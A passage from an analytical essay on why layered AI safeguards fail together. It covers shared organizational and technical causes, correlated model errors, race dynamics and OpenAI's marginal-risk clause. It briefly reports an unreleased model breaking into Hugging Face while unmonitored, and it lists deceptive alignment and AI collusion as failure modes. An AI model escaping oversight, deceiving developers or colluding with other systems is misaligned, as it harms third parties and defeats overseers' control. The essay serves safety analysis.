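The textbook calculation in which each new layer adds a "nine" relies on this rule. But the rule leaves out the possibility of a bad year in which all four layers get worse. A more general formula includes it. Imagine that an organization can be in several states, such as well staffed or short of staff. Let P(*s*) be the probability that it is in state *s*, and *f*ᵢ(*s*) the probability that layer *i* fails in that state. Then

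P(all fail) = Σₛ P(*s*) × *f*₁(*s*) × *f*₂(*s*) × … × *f*ₙ(*s*)

The probability that all the layers fail is the sum, over all states, of the probability of each state times the product of the layers' failure probabilities in that state.

The formula still treats the layers as independent within each state, so the states have to account for everything that makes layers fail together. The product rule holds if a condition weakens only one layer, because that only raises the layer's average failure rate. The rule is inaccurate when the same state affects two or more layers. It can even overestimate how often layers fail together, as it would if managers who cut the testing budget always spent the savings on monitoring.

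### A sound organization and a strained one

Suppose the developer's organization is sound 90 per cent of the time, and each layer then fails in 5 per cent of cases. For the other 10 per cent of the time it is strained, perhaps by a race with a rival or a culture that discourages bad news, and each layer fails in 55 per cent of cases. Each layer's average failure rate is still 10 per cent (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10). But the chance that all four fail together is

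0.9 × 0.05⁴ + 0.1 × 0.55⁴ ≈ 0.0092

This is about 92 times the figure for independent layers. The gap grows with the number of layers:

| Layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if they share the strained state | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0325 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0168 | 17 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0092 | 92 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0050 | 503 |

Together, the four layers are about 99 per cent reliable instead of 99.99 per cent. Strained periods make up a tenth of the time but account for more than 99.9 per cent of the cases in which all four fail.

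Testing one layer at a time would not reveal this, because each layer's average failure rate is 10 per cent in both calculations. An assessor who visited only during a sound period would measure a failure rate of 5 per cent for each layer, multiply the rates, and estimate the joint risk at about 0.000006, which is nearly 1,500 times too low.

When one layer fails, the others are also more likely to be weak. The probability that the organization is strained rises from 10 to 55 per cent, and the probability that a second layer fails too rises from 10 to 32.5 per cent. After two failures, the third layer has a 51.5 per cent chance of failing, and after three, the fourth has a 54.7 per cent chance. The executives in the "Weak Safety Culture" story fixed only the fault that the hacker had exposed, but by this arithmetic they should also have lowered their confidence in every other safeguard in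 the company.

A fifth layer of the same kind would multiply the risk by about 0.55. The product rule predicts a factor of 0.1, but the new layer would have the same managers and would also fail more than half the time under strain. Halving the time that the organization spends under strain would multiply the risk by about 0.5 without any new layer. Halving the shared cause, which Reason would call draining the swamp, therefore reduces the risk slightly more here than adding a layer.

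Adding a fifth layer, run by an outside body and failing 10 per cent of the time whatever state the developer was in, would cut the joint risk tenfold. Reducing the failure rate of the four existing layers under strain from 55 to 45 per cent would more than halve it. But reducing their failure rate only in the sound state, from 5 to 1 per cent, would achieve almost nothing, and the joint risk would still round to 0.0092.

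These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how much strain raises each layer's failure rate. If strain raised it only to 20 per cent, and the rate at other times was 8.9 per cent so that the average stayed at 10, all four layers would fail together only about twice as often as the product rule predicts. The example shows that a shared cause can remove most of the benefit of layering, but finding out whether it does so at any real company would require measurements.

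### Cheap techniques and the safety tax

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, begin with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together with probability 0.0000000001. If the techniques always failed in the same circumstances, that probability would be 0.1, and nine of the ten would add no protection. Dung and Mai try to find out where real techniques lie between these extremes, and they knew of no earlier study dedicated to this question.

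They compare seven alignment techniques, which are methods of getting an AI system to behave as people intend, with seven failure modes. A failure mode is a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety. One of the seven is that developers are unwilling or unable to pay the safety tax. The other six are:

- AI capabilities grow extremely far or in sudden jumps.
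- Models start early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims (deceptive alignment).
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly (emergent misalignment).
- Judging a piece of work turns out to be hardly easier than doing it.
- Models generalize dangerously from their alignment training to new situations.

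Dung and Mai's summary table lists neither deception nor collusion as a failure mode of iterated amplification, but they write in the text that AI systems working on separate subtasks may be prone to both. The counts below follow the text because Dung and Mai give their reasons there. The counts also follow the text on Scientist AI, where it includes extreme capability growth as a failure mode and the table has only a question mark.

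| Technique | How it works | Is an unpaid safety tax a failure mode? | How many of the other six apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the ones they like | No | 5 (all but collusion) |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another model does the rating, guided by written principles | No | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | No | 6 |
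| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | Unclear | 5 (all but deception) |
| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty | No | 2 (deception, generalization) |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but does not act | Yes | 1 (capability growth), with collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a task among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the result | Yes | 3 (deception, collusion, generalization) |

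The three techniques in the top rows are easy to adopt because they fit the way companies already train models, but they share five failure modes. A developer who used all three would therefore have much less protection than if the techniques failed independently. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone is highly risky. They recommend research on combining debate with representation engineering because each covers most of the other's weaknesses, although dangerous generalization could make both fail.

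These entries are judgements from the literature, not measurements, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. Knowing that two techniques share a failure mode is also not enough to calculate how correlated their failures are. Both may be vulnerable to a deceptive model, for example, but one may catch it nine times in ten and the other hardly ever. The entries can therefore be used to identify possible dependence, but not to put numbers into the general formula.

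The safety tax concerns the people who decide what to spend, while the other six failure modes concern AI systems and their tasks. Dung and Mai set aside the social and organizational side of safety to keep their analysis focused, but the first item on their list, the safety tax, still involves it. They expect that private companies will be unlikely to accept a high tax because of the risk of falling behind. Their remedies are also organizational: publicly funded projects that do not face the same pressure, and political action to make developers more willing and able to bear the tax.

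Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid at least half of the other failure modes, but they fail if a developer refuses to pay for them. Such a developer loses the techniques most likely to fail in different circumstances and keeps the three that tend to fail in the same ones. Representation engineering is an exception because it is cheap and exposed to few failure modes. The managers' decision therefore leaves fewer layers, and the remaining ones are more alike in how they fail.

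In the general formula, a technique that a company refuses to adopt has a failure probability of 1. Suppose two expensive techniques each fail independently 10 per cent of the time when used, and the company's managers pay for both half the time and for neither the other half. The chance that both fail is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01, or about 0.505. Planning more expensive techniques could not bring the risk below 0.5, because half the time the managers would pay for none of them.

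### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, applies the Swiss cheese model to the survival of humanity as a whole. It describes four layers, and humanity survives if any one of them holds. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If neither happens, powerful AI may still be aligned, meaning that its goals keep it from destroying humanity. The last layer is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

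Cappelen and his co-authors estimate the probability of destruction by multiplying the chance that a technical plateau fails to occur by the chances that a cultural plateau, alignment and oversight fail, each given that every earlier layer has failed. A pessimist who gives each layer a 10 per cent conditional chance of success gets 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Someone who gives each layer an even chance gets 6.25 per cent, and a strong optimist who gives each layer 90 per cent gets 0.01 per cent.

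Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct even when the layers depend on one another. For the strained organization, 0.1 × 0.325 × 0.515 × 0.547 ≈ 0.0092, the same answer as before. The person making the estimate has to build the dependence into the inputs. The optimist's 0.0001 equals the product rule's answer for four independent layers that each fail 10 per cent of the time. To justify it, the optimist must believe that oversight would still work nine times in ten in a world where science set no limit, governments agreed on no ban and alignment failed. An optimist who thinks only about how well oversight would work in general will probably overestimate that chance. Cappelen and colleagues also reject the strong optimist's figures, mainly because they think each layer faces serious difficulties of its own.

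They are less consistent about whether the layers share causes. They say early on that survival depends partly on whether the holes are independent, and they call the challenges to the different stories "structurally independent". Later they concede that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap, since a strategic conflict between AI systems and people would make both harder. Their arguments also point to a possible common cause, though they do not single it out. They expect developers' determination to build ever more powerful systems to obstruct a ban, to make alignment harder by pushing companies away from AI systems that are commercially useless because they are indifferent to people, and to erode oversight, because researchers who have a safe system will go on to build a more powerful one. Three of the four layers would then weaken for the same reason. The fourth, a technical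 plateau, would not, because it depends on what is scientifically possible.

Cappelen and colleagues also argue that most safety techniques pass through fallible bottlenecks, such as a human overseer, a shutdown switch or a programmer who writes essential monitoring code. They use these bottlenecks mainly to argue that no technique can be perfectly reliable. But if two layers depend completely on the same bottleneck, they fail together at least as often as the bottleneck does. For instance, if one engineer writes the code for both the monitor and the shutdown system, a single misunderstanding could disable both.

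Correlation raises the risk of disaster when layers back one another up, because all of them must fail, but lowers it across a series of systems when any single failure would be fatal. Cappelen and colleagues point out that small risks add up over thousands of years unless they are perfectly correlated. If 100 independent events each carry a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the total risk is about 63 per cent, but if they all turn out the same way, it is 1 per cent.

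### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers faced the question of independence long before AI developers did. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. This method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson published a direct test of that assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Leveson, an engineer, also developed the rival theory of accidents that appears in several of the AI overviews.

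Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They ran every program on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

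The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and all 27 were right in more than 99 per cent of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, and on two inputs eight failed at once. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened only about 126 times. In one pair, a Virginia program failed 2,297 times and an Irvine program 936 times. They failed together on 325 inputs, compared with about two expected by chance.

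The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but not on a computer with limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to debug.

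They cautioned that the result came from one application, small programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and mostly inexperienced programmers, though the most experienced programmer's version shared several faults with others. They said only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

The two universities had separate managers, teachers and computers, yet the same faults readily appeared at both. This suggests that assigning layers of defence to separate organizations is not enough to make the layers independent.

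### AI models that fail on the same problems

AI now makes this kind of test much cheaper. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI systems that write and run code. They tried 69 combinations of 23 models, five kinds of agent software and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Much of the overlap came from one geometrical error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many agents wrote code that calculated the circle passing through all three, although a smaller circle may contain them.

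Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible teams of three programs, with each team deciding by majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a team. The worst team failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting is a harder test than layering in one respect, because two failures out of three defeat a vote, while a hazard gets through three layers only if all three fail.

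A broader experiment suggests that this benefit falls well short of what independence would give. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used twelve models, 224 programming problems, five languages and three styles of prompt. Majority voting among five programs raised the average success rate from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independence would have allowed. When all five came from the same model, the figure was only 24 per cent. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, which is a bad sign for safety because a catastrophe is likely to begin with an unusual case.

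AI models also share errors when they judge text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people was counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected. The panel was right 72 per cent of the time, hardly better than its best single member.

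Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was equivalent to with the formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0 means one judge's errors don't help predict another's, and 1 means they always err together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Some items were hard for people too, but this shared difficulty explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the panel's shortfall in the main test. Some of the rest may come from similar training, though the experiment cannot confirm this.

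Two other experiments found even higher correlations on questions with numerical answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different small models making rough estimates of unknown quantities, so 30 answers are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

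For two layers, the correlation and the separate failure rates are all one needs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula

P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Any two layers in the strained organization have a correlation of 0.25, so the formula gives a probability of 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.0325 that both fail, as before. This correlation is lower than most that researchers have measured between AI models, but it was enough to make four layers fail together 92 times as often as independent layers would.

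Gorbett and his co-authors applied the formula to pairs of models judging the same true and false claims, a simple form of the oversight in which one model checks another. They tested 15 models, using simple classifiers called probes to read the models' internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues explain that the result also depends on how often each model errs alone, and a checker that differs more from the model it checks may be less accurate. A developer who buys a monitor from another company may therefore gain very little unless the monitor is also accurate.

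With three or more layers, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the layers fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them were wrong on 17 (5.2 per cent). A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3 per cent. The exact gap is uncertain because 17 problems is a small number, but Chen also proves that groups with the same individual error rates and pairwise correlations can differ in how often all their members fail. He attributes the excess joint failures to a common-mode atom, a set of cases on which every model fails.

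Suppose that something disables all four layers from the earlier example 2.7 per cent of the time, and that the rest of the time each fails independently with a probability of 7.5 per cent. Each layer still fails 10 per cent of the time overall, and each pair still has a correlation of 0.25. But all four now fail together about 2.7 per cent of the time, nearly three times as often as in the strained organization. A fifth layer with the same weakness would hardly help. An assessor who examined the layers only singly and in pairs would find no difference between the two organizations.

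The experiments disagree about whether better models will fail more independently. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their sample failed in ways more distinct from other models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that Goel and colleagues found the opposite, with errors becoming more correlated as capability rose. The two groups used different tasks and measures, and most of the twelve coding models were small or dated by late 2026, so neither result settles what will happen with the most capable systems.

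### Shared difficulty and shared management

All this evidence concerns shared technical causes. It gives strong reason not to assume that AI-based layers fail independently, even if different companies built the models. A filter, a monitor and an automated tester that use similar models may all miss the same attack, even when everyone at the company is doing their job well. The size of the effect varies with the task, and most of these experiments measured ordinary mistakes in code, reasoning or forecasts. The overlap could be larger when someone attacks a safeguard on purpose, because they would search for cases that defeat several models, but these experiments did not test that.

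Ghanem explains shared failures with a theory from the software engineers Eckhardt and Lee, which starts from the fact that some inputs are hard for everyone. The chance that a flaw gets past both its author and a checker is therefore the product of their average failure rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the same inputs are hard for both. This is the general formula for two layers, except that the shared cause is a difficult input instead of a strained organization. Ghanem uses the theory to criticize a common engineering standard that treats a checker as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still have the same blind spots if they license the same model.

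The criticism is fair, but the experiments provide little evidence about layers that share the same management. In each one, a single research team gave the same tasks to many programs or models under the same conditions. Nobody cut the testing budget halfway through or made the release date earlier. The experiments could therefore detect dependence caused by hard problems and similar training, but they could neither detect nor rule out dependence caused by an organization.

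To measure the organizational part, researchers would need records of several safeguards at the same company, in both sound and strained periods. They could then use Ghanem's proposed ratio, which divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the layers failed independently. For two layers in the strained organization, the ratio is 3.25 over the whole record but exactly 1 within either the sound or the strained periods alone. If the ratio fell to 1 once researchers separated the periods, that would point to a cause that varied with the state of the company. If it stayed above 1 within each period, the layers would also share a more constant weakness, such as similar models.

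Such records could reveal common failures among mediocre safeguards, but they could not confirm the tiny risks calculated by multiplying the failure rates of many layers. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. Dung and Mai's ten independent techniques would all fail together once in ten billion cases. A tester would expect to run about ten billion trials to see one such failure, so no practical test could check the independence assumption behind that figure.

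A technical dependence may also have an organizational cause. Nogueira and colleagues point out that older studies assumed separate human teams, whereas a developer using AI chooses the model, language and prompt directly. A company might use its own model to check that same model's work because this is cheap and the model is already available. That choice would be a latent condition, because the checker would be more likely to miss the errors the model made.

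## How does race pressure reach the safeguards?

Hendrycks's example of a leaked AI connects a race to weaker security, but it is hypothetical. To find such a connection at a real company, an investigator would need evidence of four steps. First, a rival makes progress or seems about to. Second, managers respond with a decision they would not otherwise have made. Third, that decision weakens a particular safeguard. Fourth, the weakness remains after the pressure has passed, so a later hazard can get through.

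The second step is the hardest to prove because it depends on what the managers would have done without the rival. A company may shorten its tests because a competitor is about to release a model, or because it has automated them, or because nothing went wrong last time. The last step is easy to overlook. If a company releases a model after three weeks of testing instead of six and nothing happens, three weeks becomes the starting point for the next schedule, even if the rival has since gone out of business.

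### Testing, staff, computing power and security

A rival's release can impose a deadline, which affects the slowest tests first. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for handling dangerous models, distinguishes fast tests from slow ones. It requires automated tests before every release it covers. "Deep dives", which can include laboratory studies or attacks on the model by human experts, take place when an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, wants more evidence. OpenAI said it needed tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, but it attributed the faster pace to technical advances, not to competitors.

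When these rules appeared, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its 2023 model. If the reports are right, they only partly support the third step. A shorter review leaves a hole only if it misses something the longer one would have caught, and a good automated test can find in an hour what used to take a week.

The evidence about staff is more disputed. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. Even if the newspaper was right, showing that race pressure weakened a safeguard would require evidence that a rival prompted the change and that some safety work was left undone afterwards.

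The computing power that a safeguard uses is easier to measure. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then made a new kind of monitoring compulsory whenever it trains its more capable models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed. A developer with a fixed number of chips would therefore get about a sixth less training out of them than a rival with the same chips and no such monitoring.

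That is a considerable safety tax. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the model that escaped ran without monitoring because the company had underestimated what it could do. A tax that large may encourage managers to believe they don't need the safeguard, but his explanation doesn't involve competition.

Security is different because a company has selfish reasons to pay for it. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, takes the company's most valuable product. Competition could still push spending below what the public needs, since the company would not bear all the harm a stolen model might do. But Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its security in August 2026. The company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was preparing to release,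 and it paused internal work that did not meet the stricter requirements.

### A clause about rivals

Release thresholds are the one safeguard for which a company has put in writing much of how race pressure can weaken it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, and also during development for one that reaches the "Critical" level. But its "Marginal risk" section allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires in a capability area, such as biology or hacking, if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection.

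OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI included the last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". The clause still drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025).

The reasoning behind the clause has some merit. When two companies sell similar models, an attacker needs only one of the models, so the companies' safeguards do not back each other up as two layers of defense would. Once a rival offers dangerous help to anyone who asks, strict limits at OpenAI prevent less harm. The argument is weaker if OpenAI's model is more capable than the rival's, or if the authorities can shut down the rival's service.

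Keeping the added risk small also depends on the rival's safeguards staying weak. Suppose three developers each block 99 per cent of dangerous requests, and a fourth releases an equally capable model that blocks only half. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the other three could cut their own protection to 51 per cent and still block more than the fourth. An attacker might gain very little from the change at first. But if the fourth developer then repairs its filter, the other three models become the easier ones to misuse. OpenAI's clause sets no date or condition for restoring the old level, though each major new model would be reviewed afresh.

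A single decision under the clause could also weaken several layers. OpenAI's possible safeguards against malicious users include training a model to refuse, monitoring its use, and limiting access to trusted customers. The clause covers the level of safeguards in a whole capability area, so a rival's release could be a common cause of holes in all of these. If several developers adopted similar clauses, one careless release could lower the safeguards at all of them, and no test of a single company's layers could reveal that dependence.

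Rivals' conduct also affects how OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, because the group takes into account the "baseline risk" from models that other companies have already released. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions of the marginal-risk clause to this judgement. The group could therefore accept a somewhat weaker safeguard because the danger already exists elsewhere, without formally relaxing any requirement.

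An explicit clause still has advantages over having none. Companies without one can also relax their rules under pressure, and they need not announce it. OpenAI promises to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, so using the clause should leave a record. The trigger is also narrow, because a rival merely getting ahead does not meet it. The clause is evidence that OpenAI has planned for relaxing its rules under pressure, but not that it has done so.

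OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document about legal requirements, added to the Preparedness Framework without replacing it. In September 2026 the company rated Astra as its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which meant stronger safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. So the threshold constrained a leading model during intense competition. By then OpenAI had also said that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows that in late September the company was still working on how to codify its newer practices, and the future of the clause depends on that work.

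### Why careful teams might skimp

The mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers one explanation of why a company would give up safety for speed even if its managers fear a disaster. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution always slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

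Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* measures how much ability matters compared with skimping on safety. When *µ* is large, teams usually differ so much in ability that skimping seldom changes the winner.

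Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability and all teams choose the same *s*, so that each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. But it might have won anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. This costs it *ε*/*n* on average. The gain and the cost balance when

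*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

No team can then do better by changing only its own choice, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. If *µ* is at least as large as *en*, no team gains by cutting corners, and every team chooses complete safety.

Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
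|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals mean less safety in every row. With five teams, each has only a one in five chance of winning, so its own recklessness usually does it no harm, while the benefit of a small lead stays the same. Lowering enmity (*e*) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk for five teams that know nothing from 60 to 20 per cent.

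Knowledge about capability makes the race more dangerous because teams can see when skimping on safety would help them. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to complete safety. A leader with a rival close behind therefore chooses very little safety, however capable it is.

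Both patterns have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one. With *µ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 per cent. When both enmity and *µ* are low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

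The model fits the wider meaning of a latent condition, which does not require a mistake. Each team chooses the best level of safety given what the others do, and the result is still dangerous.

The model explains why race pressure lowers safety, but not which safeguards weaken or how those weaknesses persist. It treats safety as a single number, so a lower *s* could mean fewer tests, weaker security or both. The race ends with the first success, which leaves no time for a weakness to persist. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a reckless team loses everything it hoped to gain if it causes a disaster. A real company might cut more corners than the model predicts, since other people would suffer most of the harm. Or it might cut fewer, because companies release many AI models in succession and can lose customers after a bad one.

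### A race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. A Safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an Unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and earned more money that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a one in five chance of being the last.

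The player who had gone furthest won a prize worth £2, but risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. For someone who had always chosen Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Safe choices reduced it in proportion. An early Unsafe choice therefore remained a risk until the end of the race, much as a latent condition persists until something triggers it.

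The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but after the first round both groups chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time. Players' general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their decisions either. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time.

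The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analyses run after these disappointments. The clearest finding was that players responded to each other. In the fullest analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average position had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, *p* = 0.002). Another regression, which allowed for general differences between pairs, gave a smaller coefficient of 0.282, which chance could more easily explain (*p* = 0.057).

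The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about 26 per cent lower odds of choosing Unsafe next (−0.296, *p* = 0.048), so players who were behind took more risks. This result was not statistically significant without controlling for the first-round choice (−0.238, *p* = 0.113). It also reversed after a player's own Unsafe choice, when those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. In simpler analyses that did not separate these situations, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices, though this could easily be chance. Falling behind may encourage risk in some situations, but the data do not show that it generally does.

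Even a solid effect would be hard to generalize to AI companies. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would act without one. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt outsiders. The stakes were a few pounds, and there were no boards, regulators or customers. Unsafe development was 50 per cent faster in the experiment, a much larger advantage than a developer would gain by skipping OpenAI's monitoring, which adds 20 per cent overhead. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge most of these limits and warn against treating the associations as causal.

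They suggest transparency as one remedy. This need not conflict with the finding of Armstrong and his co-authors that knowledge makes races more dangerous, because the two concern different kinds of information. In the mathematical model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, and a close race makes the leader reckless. In the experiment, players could also see how safely their rivals were behaving, and a Safe choice by one made a Safe choice by the other more likely. A company might therefore do more good by publishing its safety tests than its progress, although the experiment did not test this, because every player saw both kinds of information.

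### What experts expect from competition

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. Their mean severity rating for "competitive dynamics" was 3.49 out of 5, which put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

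The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition by 2030 at 16.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6) if companies and governments took no additional measures. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. With practical, affordable measures, the estimate fell to 7 per cent. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12 per cent. The difference may be because the experts think competition is easier to control, but Saeri and colleagues caution that their study design cannot distinguish this from other explanations.

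These figures summarize beliefs, and they depend on how each expert imagined the measures. They also conflict somewhat with the experts' choices of the three risks that worried them most, because competition was not among the five most popular choices. This may be because experts rated severity only in areas they knew well, while everyone could choose from the whole list of concerns.

A larger problem is that the list includes both competition and the harms it might cause. The definition given to the experts describes a race that increases the risk of developers releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems". If a rushed release led to a cyberattack, the same catastrophe could count under competition, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks. The ratings therefore show that experts take race pressure seriously, but they don't measure how much of the danger from weak safeguards comes from it.

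Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, avoid this overlap by calling races a "risk amplifier" that makes every other category of risk more likely and more severe. This is much closer to Reason's placement of decision makers behind the layers. They also write that races create pressure to deploy systems before adequate testing, which identifies testing as one safeguard that races affect. Their broader claim that competition worsens every kind of risk would need a similar link for each kind.

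### When rivalry rewards caution

Competition can also strengthen safeguards. A bank choosing between two AI suppliers may prefer the one less likely to leak its customers' data, so a supplier can win business through better security. This works best for failures that buyers can see and that happen often enough to affect a supplier's reputation. It works less well for a catastrophe that has never happened, because customers can hardly tell which supplier has made it less likely.

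Developers can also accept delays during a race. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes how the company slowed its work on Astra and paused some training in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards. A company under overwhelming pressure would not have done this, but the pause does not prove that there was no pressure. Managers may resist pressure once, after an alarming incident, and still give way to it in many smaller decisions about staff or schedules.

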